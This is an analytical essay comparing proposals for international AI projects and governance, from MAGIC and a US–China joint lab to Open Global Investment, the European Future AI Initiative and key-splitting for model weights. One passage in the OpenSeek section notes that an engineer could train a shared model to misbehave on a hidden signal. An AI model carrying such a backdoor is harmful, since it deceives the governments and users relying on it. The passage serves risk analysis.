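Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would offer China shares in its most sensitive project, which also seems unlikely given Washington's policy towards China. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reports on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries aligned with the United States on AI. The letter warns that members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of about two dozen countries concerned with chips and minerals, cannot also join conflicting initiatives. China had launched a rival AI organisation in July, and Washington objects to Kazakhstan's membership of both groups. However, Ruberry notes that Washington has also tentatively approached Beijing about coordination, including a possible hotline.

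### Belfield's public-private partnership

An earlier plan would ask less of Washington. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that governments could build up over years or decades:

- National regulation would begin with companies reporting any training run above about 10²⁶ operations. Regulators might later have to approve the run and the model's release.
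- An International AI Agency would set common standards, check compliance and promote access to AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Its model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models.

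The scheme depends on the threat of cutting off a country's access to chips. New generations arrive so quickly that a country can't stockpile enough to stay competitive, so the threat would remain effective. This assumes that progress will continue to require much more compute, and Belfield says his case would be much weaker otherwise. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 with far less compute, which suggests that a country without the newest chips could still follow a few months behind. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy. Belfield defends his nuclear analogy on the grounds that training, like uranium enrichment, needs large and visible facilities, even though the finished model is only a file.

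The partnership would begin with a pilot in which members ordered the next generation of chips in advance, built a data centre and trained one frontier model under strict safety rules. If that went well, they would repeat this with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. Chipmakers would eventually sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, while other developers bought the previous generation. Private projects would gradually join without any government having to ban them.

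Allies would have no formal vote in Belfield's proposal. He thinks equal votes or a consensus rule could produce deadlock or let others outvote the United States, so Washington would consult its partners and then decide. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. Each ally's payment put it in one of three tiers, which determined how much technology it received and when it got its aircraft. He acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

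Belfield ranks the partnership against a private and a national project on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It loses to a national project on security and comes last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgments, not measurements. The claim about peacefulness is the most doubtful. He argues that a rival would worry less about a surprise attack, because a president could not easily persuade so many allies and companies to take part in secret. But if Washington makes the decisions and hosts the data centres, it may not need to persuade them.

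| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Allied influence | Any four founders can block a major decision | Consultation and the right to leave |
| Limit on outside training | A treaty threshold, with a loss of AI trade for violators | First claim on the newest chips |
| Location of data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | The United States |
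| Who judges compliance | The project's members, by vote | A separate agency |
| China | Could buy shares | Outside, but might agree to mutual monitoring |

Belfield's plan has the advantage of a separate agency. Under MacAskill's plan, members would vote on whether an outside country was in good standing, and would therefore be deciding whether to shut a competitor out of the market.

The right to leave is worth much more to some allies than to others. The Netherlands could stop sending chip-making machines, and the loss would hurt the United States for years. Britain or Canada would mostly have contributed researchers and money, and could not easily recover either, as Britain found after 1945. Such countries have the most to gain from MacAskill's founders' rule, under which they count equally with the countries that make the chips.

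## One global laboratory, a US–Chinese laboratory, or shares open to the world

MacAskill's and Belfield's plans would both leave the United States in charge and exclude most of the world. Other writers have proposed plans that include more countries. One would ban advanced AI everywhere except in a single global laboratory, and another would merge the best American and Chinese laboratories. The least disruptive plan would leave AI with companies and invite people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them.

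### MAGIC: a monopoly under a moratorium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that testing a finished model may come too late, because a model can become dangerous during training. They would therefore let only one institution in the world train advanced AI, where people would monitor training runs and could abort them.

Everyone else would have to train their models with less than about 10²⁴ operations. This limit was already strict in 2023 and would be drastic now. xAI used roughly 500 times as many operations to train Grok 4, and MacAskill's proposed limit is a thousand times higher than this one. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit as methods improved. Companies could still build narrow systems for uses such as medical imaging or fraud detection.

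The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they revealed secrets. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The example is odd because Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from that project to the Soviet Union.

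Any country could join the treaty, but few would see inside the laboratory. It would choose researchers for their expertise, subject to security checks and some balance between nationalities. Members would first receive scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to copy. If the laboratory later built safe general-purpose AI, members would also share the economic gains. The paper gives no voting rule and no formula for dividing the gains, so a country would give up the right to build advanced AI in return for a share of unknown size. Giving up that right would be a large loss for the United States but a small one for a country with no AI industry.

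Secrecy would also limit what the laboratory could publish about safety. If its researchers found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller, more understandable model, someone outside could apply that method to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member countries.

### Who would enforce the ban

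The paper sets aside whether governments would accept a moratorium and what laws they would need to enforce one, but it sketches some tools. Governments would order cloud companies, which already measure their customers' use, to refuse large training runs. They would later keep a directory of AI chips and stop exporting chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. But Google is both a cloud company and a leading developer, so it would have to police itself, and a secret government project could avoid commercial clouds.

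Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national moratoria and then turning them into a treaty. That raises the same problem of stages as the Baruch Plan. The paper's more hopeful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers of those chemicals had substitutes to sell, and nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that would be as profitable or as useful to an army.

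Later proposals have shifted the emphasis from the laboratory to the ban. *A Narrow Path*, a longer 2024 plan that Miotti co-wrote and Rendall and colleagues cite, would begin by prohibiting superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at all mental work) for 20 years. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

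*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives more attention to enforcement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe applications. The coalition would track chips and check what their owners used them for, because its members would not trust each other.

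Putting a ban ahead of a joint laboratory seems right. A ban that works would give governments time to decide whether they want a joint laboratory, whereas a laboratory without a ban would be one more competitor. But a ban alone offers governments less, so it is harder to persuade the state that is ahead to accept it.

### OpenSeek

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think the United States and China will never agree to give up frontier AI. Doing so would also mean giving up new medicines and economic growth, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on houses and hospitals. They also think racing is dangerous, because a country that is falling behind might attack before its rival becomes unbeatable.

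Their solution depends on models costing nothing to copy. The leading country could let its rival catch up at once by handing over its best model, but the rival would have no reason to believe it had received the best one. They therefore propose that the two countries merge two of their top laboratories, say OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one, perhaps called OpenSeek, and that both governments put their AI investment into it. As long as OpenSeek remained the best laboratory in the world, each country would know that it had the best model.

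OpenSeek would train one base model and adapt it separately to each country's politics and values. The partners would also split inference compute, the chips that run finished models, roughly equally. A country that could run only one copy for every 10,000 of its rival's would still be far weaker. This may be the hardest term to meet. If the split covered all the AI compute that Epoch AI places in the two countries, 72% of the world's total in the United States and 10% in China, each would need 41%. The United States would have to give up:

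(72 − 41) ÷ 72 = 43% of its compute

The alternative would be to let China catch up by buying more chips, which is what American export controls are meant to prevent.

One attraction of the plan is that engineers would share information informally. When engineers from competing companies talk at parties in Silicon Valley, each company risks losing an advantage. But Goldstein and Salib argue that if two countries want to advance together, such "leaks are a feature". OpenSeek would therefore need much less internal secrecy than MAGIC. Leaks to anyone else would still be a problem, because a terrorist group or a third government could learn from the same conversations.

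### Could two rivals trust a shared site?

The opposite of a joint laboratory is a national crash programme. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 recommendation by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The same study warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Even Belfield, who rates a national project best for security, thinks other states would fear its AI being used against them.

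*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) weighs the advantages and disadvantages of a joint laboratory against those of an "AGI Manhattan Project". It describes what the laboratory would do, how it could protect sensitive research, and how it should respond if its work revealed a threat to global security. It draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, as a model for the laboratory's rules and management. They are a good model for preventing accidents but a weaker one for managing rivals. France helped China build one in Wuhan, but foreign investigators studying the origins of Covid-19 in the city still complained that China withheld data.

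If OpenSeek were in California, American police could seize the building, but a China that already had a full copy of the current weights would lose only its part in training the next model. The United States would be in the same position if the laboratory were in Shanghai. Sharing copies therefore makes the choice of host less important than it was for a uranium plant. Dividing the laboratory's chips between the two countries would reduce the risk further. Goldstein and Salib do not say where the laboratory would be.

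A secret national project is a more serious worry. Either government could take the latest model home and train it further, using methods its own engineers had learned at OpenSeek. The joint laboratory would give the cheater an excellent starting point, but the cheater would lead the other country only by what it had added in secret. In an intelligence explosion, however, even that small lead could grow quickly. To rule out secret projects, the partners would need to inspect each other's large data centres, so OpenSeek would need much of the same verification as a moratorium.

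Each side would also worry about sabotage. An engineer could train the base model to misbehave when given a hidden signal, and adapting the model to each country might not remove the fault. Each side would want its own experts to examine the training data and code, which would slow the work.

The International Space Station shows that rivals can keep sharing a site during a war, but Russia and the United States each supplied something the other needed every day. By contrast, each of OpenSeek's partners would have a working model and trained staff if it left. A shared testing centre would require much less trust, because neither country would have to give up its own projects, and it would fit what they already agree on. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Swiss security institute GCSP, finds that developers and regulators in several countries,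 including China, favour testing for the most serious dangers before release.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, starts from what already exists. One or more companies would build AGI, under an arrangement with five elements:

1. People, funds and governments around the world can buy shares.
2. Legal and practical safeguards make it hard for any government to seize the company.
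3. The company has stronger internal governance than ordinary large firms.
4. The host government sets rules for responsible development, or forms a partnership with the company.
5. Governments add international agreements as far as they find them desirable and feasible.

Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, calls this "basically the status quo" and says he is not strongly convinced of the idea. He wants people to compare it with more radical plans.

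The main advantage of opening shares to the world is speed. Company law already exists, private investors can supply much of the money, and governments can sign treaties later. Even with the United States willing to lead, governments took two years to reach Intelsat's interim agreement after American law authorised it.

Bostrom also thinks the plan would appeal to the people who would have to accept it. Founders and investors would keep their companies, so they would resist the plan less than nationalisation. Influential shareholders at home and abroad would have a personal reason to oppose a later seizure. A foreign government that could share in the profits would have a little less reason to race, though he accepts that this would not make America's rivals abandon their own projects today.

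He also argues that American property law protects foreigners better than American treaties do. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and it cut Britain off in 1946 despite the wartime agreements. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. This protects an investor's money, but it is much less useful to a government that bought shares to gain influence, because compensation does not replace a vote. Washington can also restrict a company's products without touching its shares. When export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers around the world lost access, although investors kept all their shares.

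A national project could also be less equal than the stock market. Bostrom compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small, and it says little about control when shares carry different numbers of votes. In his example of a company, the three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. An investor with just 0.1% of the shares, all in the top class, could outvote the owners of the other 99.9% if they had ordinary shares:

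0.1 × 1,000 = 100 votes, against 99.9 × 1 = 99.9

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how easily a company can spread ownership while a few people keep control.

The most important objection is that shareholders do not control dangerous uses. A pension fund in Jakarta could own part of the company and have no way to stop it from helping the US military. Bostrom replies that the host government could block dangerous products or halt development. If events moved too fast for ordinary regulation, officials could work inside the company. Foreign governments could vote their shares, put pressure on Washington, regulate the company's products in their own countries, and as a last resort seize data centres there. He adds that critics should compare his plan with realistic alternatives, and that foreigners would have even less say in an American Manhattan Project for AI.

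That is a good answer to supporters of a national project, but not to a country that could get a vote in an allied project, because the host government, which other countries want to restrain, would keep most of the control.

Some readers objected to who would profit from the plan rather than to its controls. One, who had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic, thought it would legitimise enormous rewards for founders and investors who had made the world less safe. Someone replied that people who had followed the existing rules should not be punished, and suggested that governments could add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion.

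### What a share in Anthropic buys

Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 shows how little control a share can give its holder. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the terms in the company's October filing. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...".

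Even if a government bought every Class A share, the founders would outvote it by 50.1 to 49.9. It could win only if the founders failed to reach a majority among themselves, in which case their votes would be divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The founders lose their votes once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

The general shareholder vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees, who choose their own successors, include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the head of a Washington think tank on national security. None represents a foreign government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would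 leave public shareholders with even less control.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, in shares with no vote on general matters. Suppliers get their leverage from contracts instead. Zinner reports that these contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that suppliers have used them to pressure the company. A country with an essential chip industry might likewise gain more from the terms of a supply contract than from a block of shares.

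Anthropic is not unusual in having more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 did too. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that Elon Musk is entitled to about 42% of SpaceX's cash flows but controls more than 80% of the votes.

Special shares could also help with a conversion. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board through one share that has no claim on profits. A company could issue a similar share to a body representing several governments, with the right to choose some directors or veto the release of a model. The governments would gain formal control without buying the company. They would still need the founders' consent or a law requiring the company to issue the share, and they would have to stop the company from moving its best work into another firm.

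### Who is left out, and how soon each could start

| | MAGIC | OpenSeek | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is left out | Countries that refuse the treaty, which lose access to chips; most members' scientists | Every country except the United States and China | People with nothing to invest, and investors the host government bars |
| Who has the final say | Undecided | The two governments, though with no rule for settling disputes | The host government and whoever holds the controlling shares |
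| What someone must enforce | A worldwide limit on training | A ban on better secret projects, and an equal split of compute | Shareholders' rights and the host's safety rules |
| How soon it could start | After national bans and a treaty, so probably years | After both governments agree and two companies merge | Now |

The share plan can start first because it changes the least, but it might be less open in practice than its name suggests. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the US may restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese entities and that China may respond in kind. A government that blocks Chinese customers is unlikely to welcome large Chinese shareholders.

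Bostrom thinks the prospect of the United States, China and other important countries all closing their own projects in favour of a joint one is "quite remote". If that became possible, he suggests, they might also agree to let one American company lead and to invest in it as shareholders. This seems less likely than a joint laboratory, because China would be giving up its own programme for shares in a company that is subject to American law. Bostrom concedes that states might prefer the joint laboratory.

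OpenSeek would also face resistance from outside. Taiwan and the Netherlands could demand a place in exchange for chips and the machines that make them, and other excluded countries would have a strong reason to build their own laboratory.

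## Laboratories built without the leading state: the Blueprint and the European Future AI Initiative

Most plans for joint AI projects need the consent of the country that is ahead. Countries that are behind could instead build their own laboratory and negotiate later, when they have more to offer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for this approach. On 2 December 2026, seven European governments launched a joint laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It has different aims from the Blueprint's project and far less money than that project would need.

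### The choice facing "bridge powers"

Abecassis and colleagues address what they call AI bridge powers, countries that have good researchers, data and some compute but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They don't list these countries, but their chart of the world's compute groups together the G7 members other than the United States (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan). The 29 signatories also include researchers in Sweden and South Korea and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government.

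The memo argues that if these countries rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off, but if they avoid it, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Subsidising a national champion would not help much, because each country would pay for the same infrastructure and still trail the leaders. In a table comparing four strategies, only a multinational partnership does well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. Abecassis and colleagues took the table from an earlier paper, *An Airbus for AI*, and added their own proposal.

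Events in 2026 have supported their worry about dependence. When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, foreign customers could only wait. The prediction about open-weight models has held up less well so far. It was that security agencies would discourage the release of the strongest ones, letting closed models pull further ahead, but Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed. A joint laboratory would therefore have to compete with free models that are catching up. It could still be useful to governments that don't want to run an army or a tax office on Chinese weights, or that fear Chinese companies will stop publishing them.

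### Could they train a frontier model?

The economic argument for pooling is simple. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. The cost of training it is the same whether one country uses it or twenty. Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate that xAI's Grok 4 cost $480 million to train in 2025, excluding salaries, and assume that the cost of a leading run grows 2.4-fold each year. By 2028 that gives:

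$0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

Seven countries sharing such a run equally would pay about $950 million each. The cost of the leading compute cluster, $3 billion in 2025, would rise to about $21 billion by then. A laboratory also needs money for experiments, failed runs, staff and the next model.

These projections are shaky, as the memo acknowledges. It cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that runs would cost $5–10 billion as early as 2026, while the memo's own trend gives $1.15 billion for that year. Continuing that trend to 2030 gives about $38 billion, but MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of medium-sized countries could afford $38 billion but almost certainly not $1 trillion.

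The partners would also start with little compute. The memo's chart, based on Epoch AI's data on large clusters in October 2025, shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) in the United States and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, or about 7% as many. Abecassis and colleagues relied on planned facilities to narrow the gap, mainly five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That date now looks much too early, because the EU only opened its call for gigafactories in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The EU now wants seven, and Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) reports almost €10 billion in public funding.

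The most quoted figure on talent, that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, overstates the pool of potential recruits. The list comes from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning", and the 87 can include someone born in France who has spent 15 years at Google in California, or someone from a country that would never join. Citation counts also reflect past publications, while a frontier laboratory needs many engineers who have recently run very large training jobs. Abecassis and colleagues hope to bring people home with high salaries, ample computing power and a project they can believe in. Some would probably come, though their current employers could raise their own offers.

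The best argument Abecassis and colleagues make is that a laboratory may not need to match the leaders' spending. They point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. The cheaply trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in the same month as their memo, supports the point. The partnership would look for better algorithms and concentrate on reliability, which hospitals, banks and governments value and which the memo considers an unmet need in the market. But Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest security tasks are a reason for caution. The memo also warns that leading AI may soon speed up AI research, leaving followers further behind. This would hurt the partnership too, since it would begin as a follower.

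### Governance without a voting rule

Abecassis and colleagues want a few central sites where researchers can work together, with computing spread more widely among members. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or people, and receive proportionate rights to the models. Governments would supervise the project but leave its managers free to act quickly. Some countries could join only as research partners, depending partly on the security risks.

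The memo leaves the hardest choices to the founding members, who would have to agree on a voting rule and decide whether members would license the models, use them through a central service or publish them. According to the memo, members with different interests would find it harder than a single state would to withhold the technology from everyone else. That may be true, but if decisions required unanimity, one member could also block a release that the others wanted.

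The memo has no separate security plan either. It recommends relying as little as possible on computers that foreigners own or host, because the owner could tamper with a model or switch it off. It also calls for rules to protect trade secrets, but it does not explain how to vet staff from many countries or stop one of them from copying the model's weights, as Khan copied centrifuge designs at Urenco's Dutch subcontractor. If the partnership reached the frontier, it would need the same protection against spies as an American laboratory, and probably at more sites.

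The partners would still depend on the United States even if they avoided foreign computers. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that sufficient computing power in practice means American-produced chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The US government could therefore restrict the project's growth without joining it.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded EFAI with the European Commission. The Élysée's official communiqué, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes it as an open, non-profit research laboratory. It will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets three or more EU countries create a joint body that can sign contracts and own property. The Commission has promised to speed up the consortium's approval. Telecompaper's *EU countries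 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

EU law requires an EDIC to have an assembly of members and a director, and its statutes must set out the members' voting rights. EFAI also has an advisory committee. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that the committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS.

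The governments expect to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. GPUs are the chips used for most AI training.

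EFAI is mainly looking for new research directions, not trying to match today's frontier models. The communiqué puts its plans under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", although Telecompaper describes it as a laboratory for frontier models. According to the Élysée, it will take on research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs too much computing and engineering for universities. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French trade-press article, gives models of the physical world as an example. The governments say they will continue to support Europe's existing AI companies separately. They also hope EFAI will keep researchers in Europe and produce new start-ups.

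The same summit produced other plans that are easy to confuse with EFAI. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Siemens, Airbus, Mistral and ASML, backed industrial AI projects whose funding is still undecided. One is a privately funded centre that would design chips for robotics, defence, aerospace and cars, with the first designs due by 2028. Even if the centre succeeds, it may do little to replace the American chips that large training runs need.

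### How small it is

A hundred million GPU hours sounds like a lot. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, it is:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running day and night

That is about half the size of Jupiter, a German public supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs. If the chips were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, so EFAI's public allowance for a year would cover less than a third of a training run that xAI completed in 2025. Newer chips could raise the number of operations several times over. The same allowance would cover more than 25 runs the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's, which is plenty for testing new designs.

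The private money averages €160 million a year. For comparison, one new public machine in Finland costs €387.8 million (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and six countries are paying for it, and it too will use AMD chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*).

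| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| EFAI's private commitments, per year | €160 million |
| LUMI-AI, the Finnish supercomputer | €388 million |
| Training Grok 4 in 2025 | $480 million |
| Hardware for the leading cluster in 2025 | $3 billion |
| Public funding for the EU's gigafactories | Almost €10 billion |
| American companies' AI infrastructure in 2025, as forecast | More than $300 billion |

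The public GPU time would add about €200 million a year at an assumed price of €2 an hour, bringing EFAI's annual budget to roughly €360 million. American companies expected to spend several hundred times as much on infrastructure in 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of their data centres serve customers, while EFAI only has to do research. Even so, EFAI is very unlikely to produce a frontier model on this budget unless it finds a much cheaper way to train one.

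### Airbus and the claim about leverage

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership could influence the leading states without overtaking them. Its members would have an alternative if the United States cut them off, and something to offer if the leading states negotiated rules for AI. They cite Airbus as a precedent, though only in passing.

French and German firms founded Airbus in 1970, when American manufacturers dominated the market for large airliners, and governments lent it much of the money to develop its aircraft. Airbus eventually gave Europe bargaining power. By 1992 the United States took it seriously enough to sign an agreement limiting direct government support to a third of an aircraft's development costs. Airbus's first airliner flew with American engines, made by General Electric, which supports the idea that a challenger can begin with foreign components.

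But Airbus had a long time to catch up. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding. Airlines keep an aircraft for decades and want a second supplier, so a late entrant with a good product could still sell it. An AI model, by contrast, may be out of date within a year. General Electric also had good reason to keep selling engines to Airbus, whereas the US government already restricts exports of AI chips for security reasons.

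A joint laboratory's leverage depends on what its members could use without it. Suppose they have access to American models, the best open-weight model is six months behind those, and the laboratory's own model is nine months behind. If Washington cuts off access, the members can switch to the open-weight model and fall back six months, with or without the laboratory. The laboratory strengthens their position only if its model is better than the open-weight one, or if they can trust it with work they would not give to the open-weight one.

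An independent capability has sometimes changed the leading state's terms. Britain regained American nuclear cooperation in 1958, after it had built its own bombs, and Europe stopped depending on American launches once Ariane flew. In both cases the newcomer had a working system. A laboratory with only a promising research programme would be in a weaker position. For now the Netherlands gets more leverage from ASML's chip-making machines than it is likely to get from its part in EFAI.

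EFAI's openness further weakens its bargaining power, because it is hard to demand anything in return for a discovery that has already been published. If EFAI discovers a better kind of AI and publishes the method, American and Chinese companies can use the method at once, with far more compute. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Openness may still be the right choice for a research laboratory, since it attracts scientists and lets outsiders check the results.

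A joint laboratory could also help its members negotiate if the United States one day offered allies a place in its own project. The seven governments would have a shared organisation and staff who could judge the offer. They would be harder to divide, as the Europeans were when they insisted on negotiating over Intelsat together. But they might also refuse to give up jobs at their own laboratory, which would complicate a merger.

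### Another racer, or one that starts too late

A new frontier developer might make the race more dangerous by giving every competitor another rival. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible laboratory would attract researchers who care about safety, and that companies would have to improve their own practices to keep them. This could happen on a small scale, but politicians may not fund a laboratory for that reason. At the close of the Paris summit, President Macron said Europeans had to accelerate and "can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

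The closer a laboratory came to the frontier, the more influence it would give its members, but the more it would also pressure other developers to hurry. Supporters therefore can't promise much leverage without some racing. EFAI, at its present size, is unlikely to cause much of either, though a discovery that made training far cheaper could speed up every developer.

The more serious objection to EFAI is that it may come too late. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues wrote that many experts expected superhuman general AI within five to ten years, and warned that time to act was running out. A laboratory that opens in the spring of 2027 and then looks for new methods may have few results before the early 2030s. A larger budget could take years to arrange. The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), an open letter from European scientists and entrepreneurs, warns that whatever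 the EU leaves out of its 2028–2034 budget will not exist before 2035.

The memo responds to this uncertainty by arguing that the investment would pay off even if the laboratory never reached the frontier, because members would still get trained staff, good data and useful computers. If AI progress stalled, coordination would have cost them little and the infrastructure would still serve national priorities. This argument is reasonable for spending €1 billion on research but much weaker for the tens of billions that frontier infrastructure would require, because Abecassis and colleagues themselves say that only frontier-competitive models would free members from the choice between dependency and weakness.

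## How partners could keep control of model weights and data centres

Countries that join an American-led project instead of building their own laboratory would have votes, but many of the machines would be in the United States. If the United States lost a vote it cared about, it could send police into the data centres, remove the foreign staff and carry on. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan therefore calls for encrypted weights split among the nine founders, kill switches that all nine can access, and half of the data centres to be outside the United States. The plan includes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

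### Splitting a key among nine governments

Threshold secret sharing splits a secret number among several holders so that a set number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line:

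y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (from 13) and 5 (from 16). The first two holders find the slope by subtracting the first share from the second, which gives 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the value at x = 1 to get the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair of holders would get the same answer.

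One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, and each of the eleven possible secrets fits this with some slope. For example, a secret of 7 fits with a slope of 3, and a secret of 8 fits with a slope of 2.

Nine founders with a two-thirds rule would encrypt the weights and split the key instead of the weights, because the key is far smaller. They would encode the key in a curve that takes six points to determine, and each founder would hold one point. Any six founders could then unlock the weights, and any four could block this by refusing, because only five points would be left.

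This matches the founders' rule in Forethought's plan but not the votes by investment. The United States would have most of the votes but only one of the nine shares, so six allies could unlock the weights without it. The United States would probably not agree to that. The founders could instead make the key the sum of two numbers, give one to the United States, and split the other so that any five of the eight allies could rebuild it. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and five allies, so either the United States alone or any four allies could block it.

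The mathematics of splitting a key is well established, and companies already protect valuable keys this way. The weak points are in how governments would use it. Whoever creates the key knows all of it before splitting it, so the founders would need to create it jointly, which known methods allow. Training also produces unencrypted weights, so the state hosting the training run could secretly keep a copy. If four founders lost their shares, nobody could decrypt the weights again.

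### Running a model exposes its weights

A chip has to decrypt a frontier model's weights to use them, because methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow. So once six founders have agreed to run a model, the threshold scheme protects only the stored copies.

Confidential computing is the main attempt to protect the running copy. The hardware decrypts data only inside a protected area, so the company operating the server can't read it. The hardware also signs a report on the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The founders could check this report, then send their shares of the key directly into the protected area, which would rebuild the key without revealing it to anyone.

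This technology is already on sale. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 chip left its main memory and its links to other chips unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a whole rack of 72 chips and is in full production.

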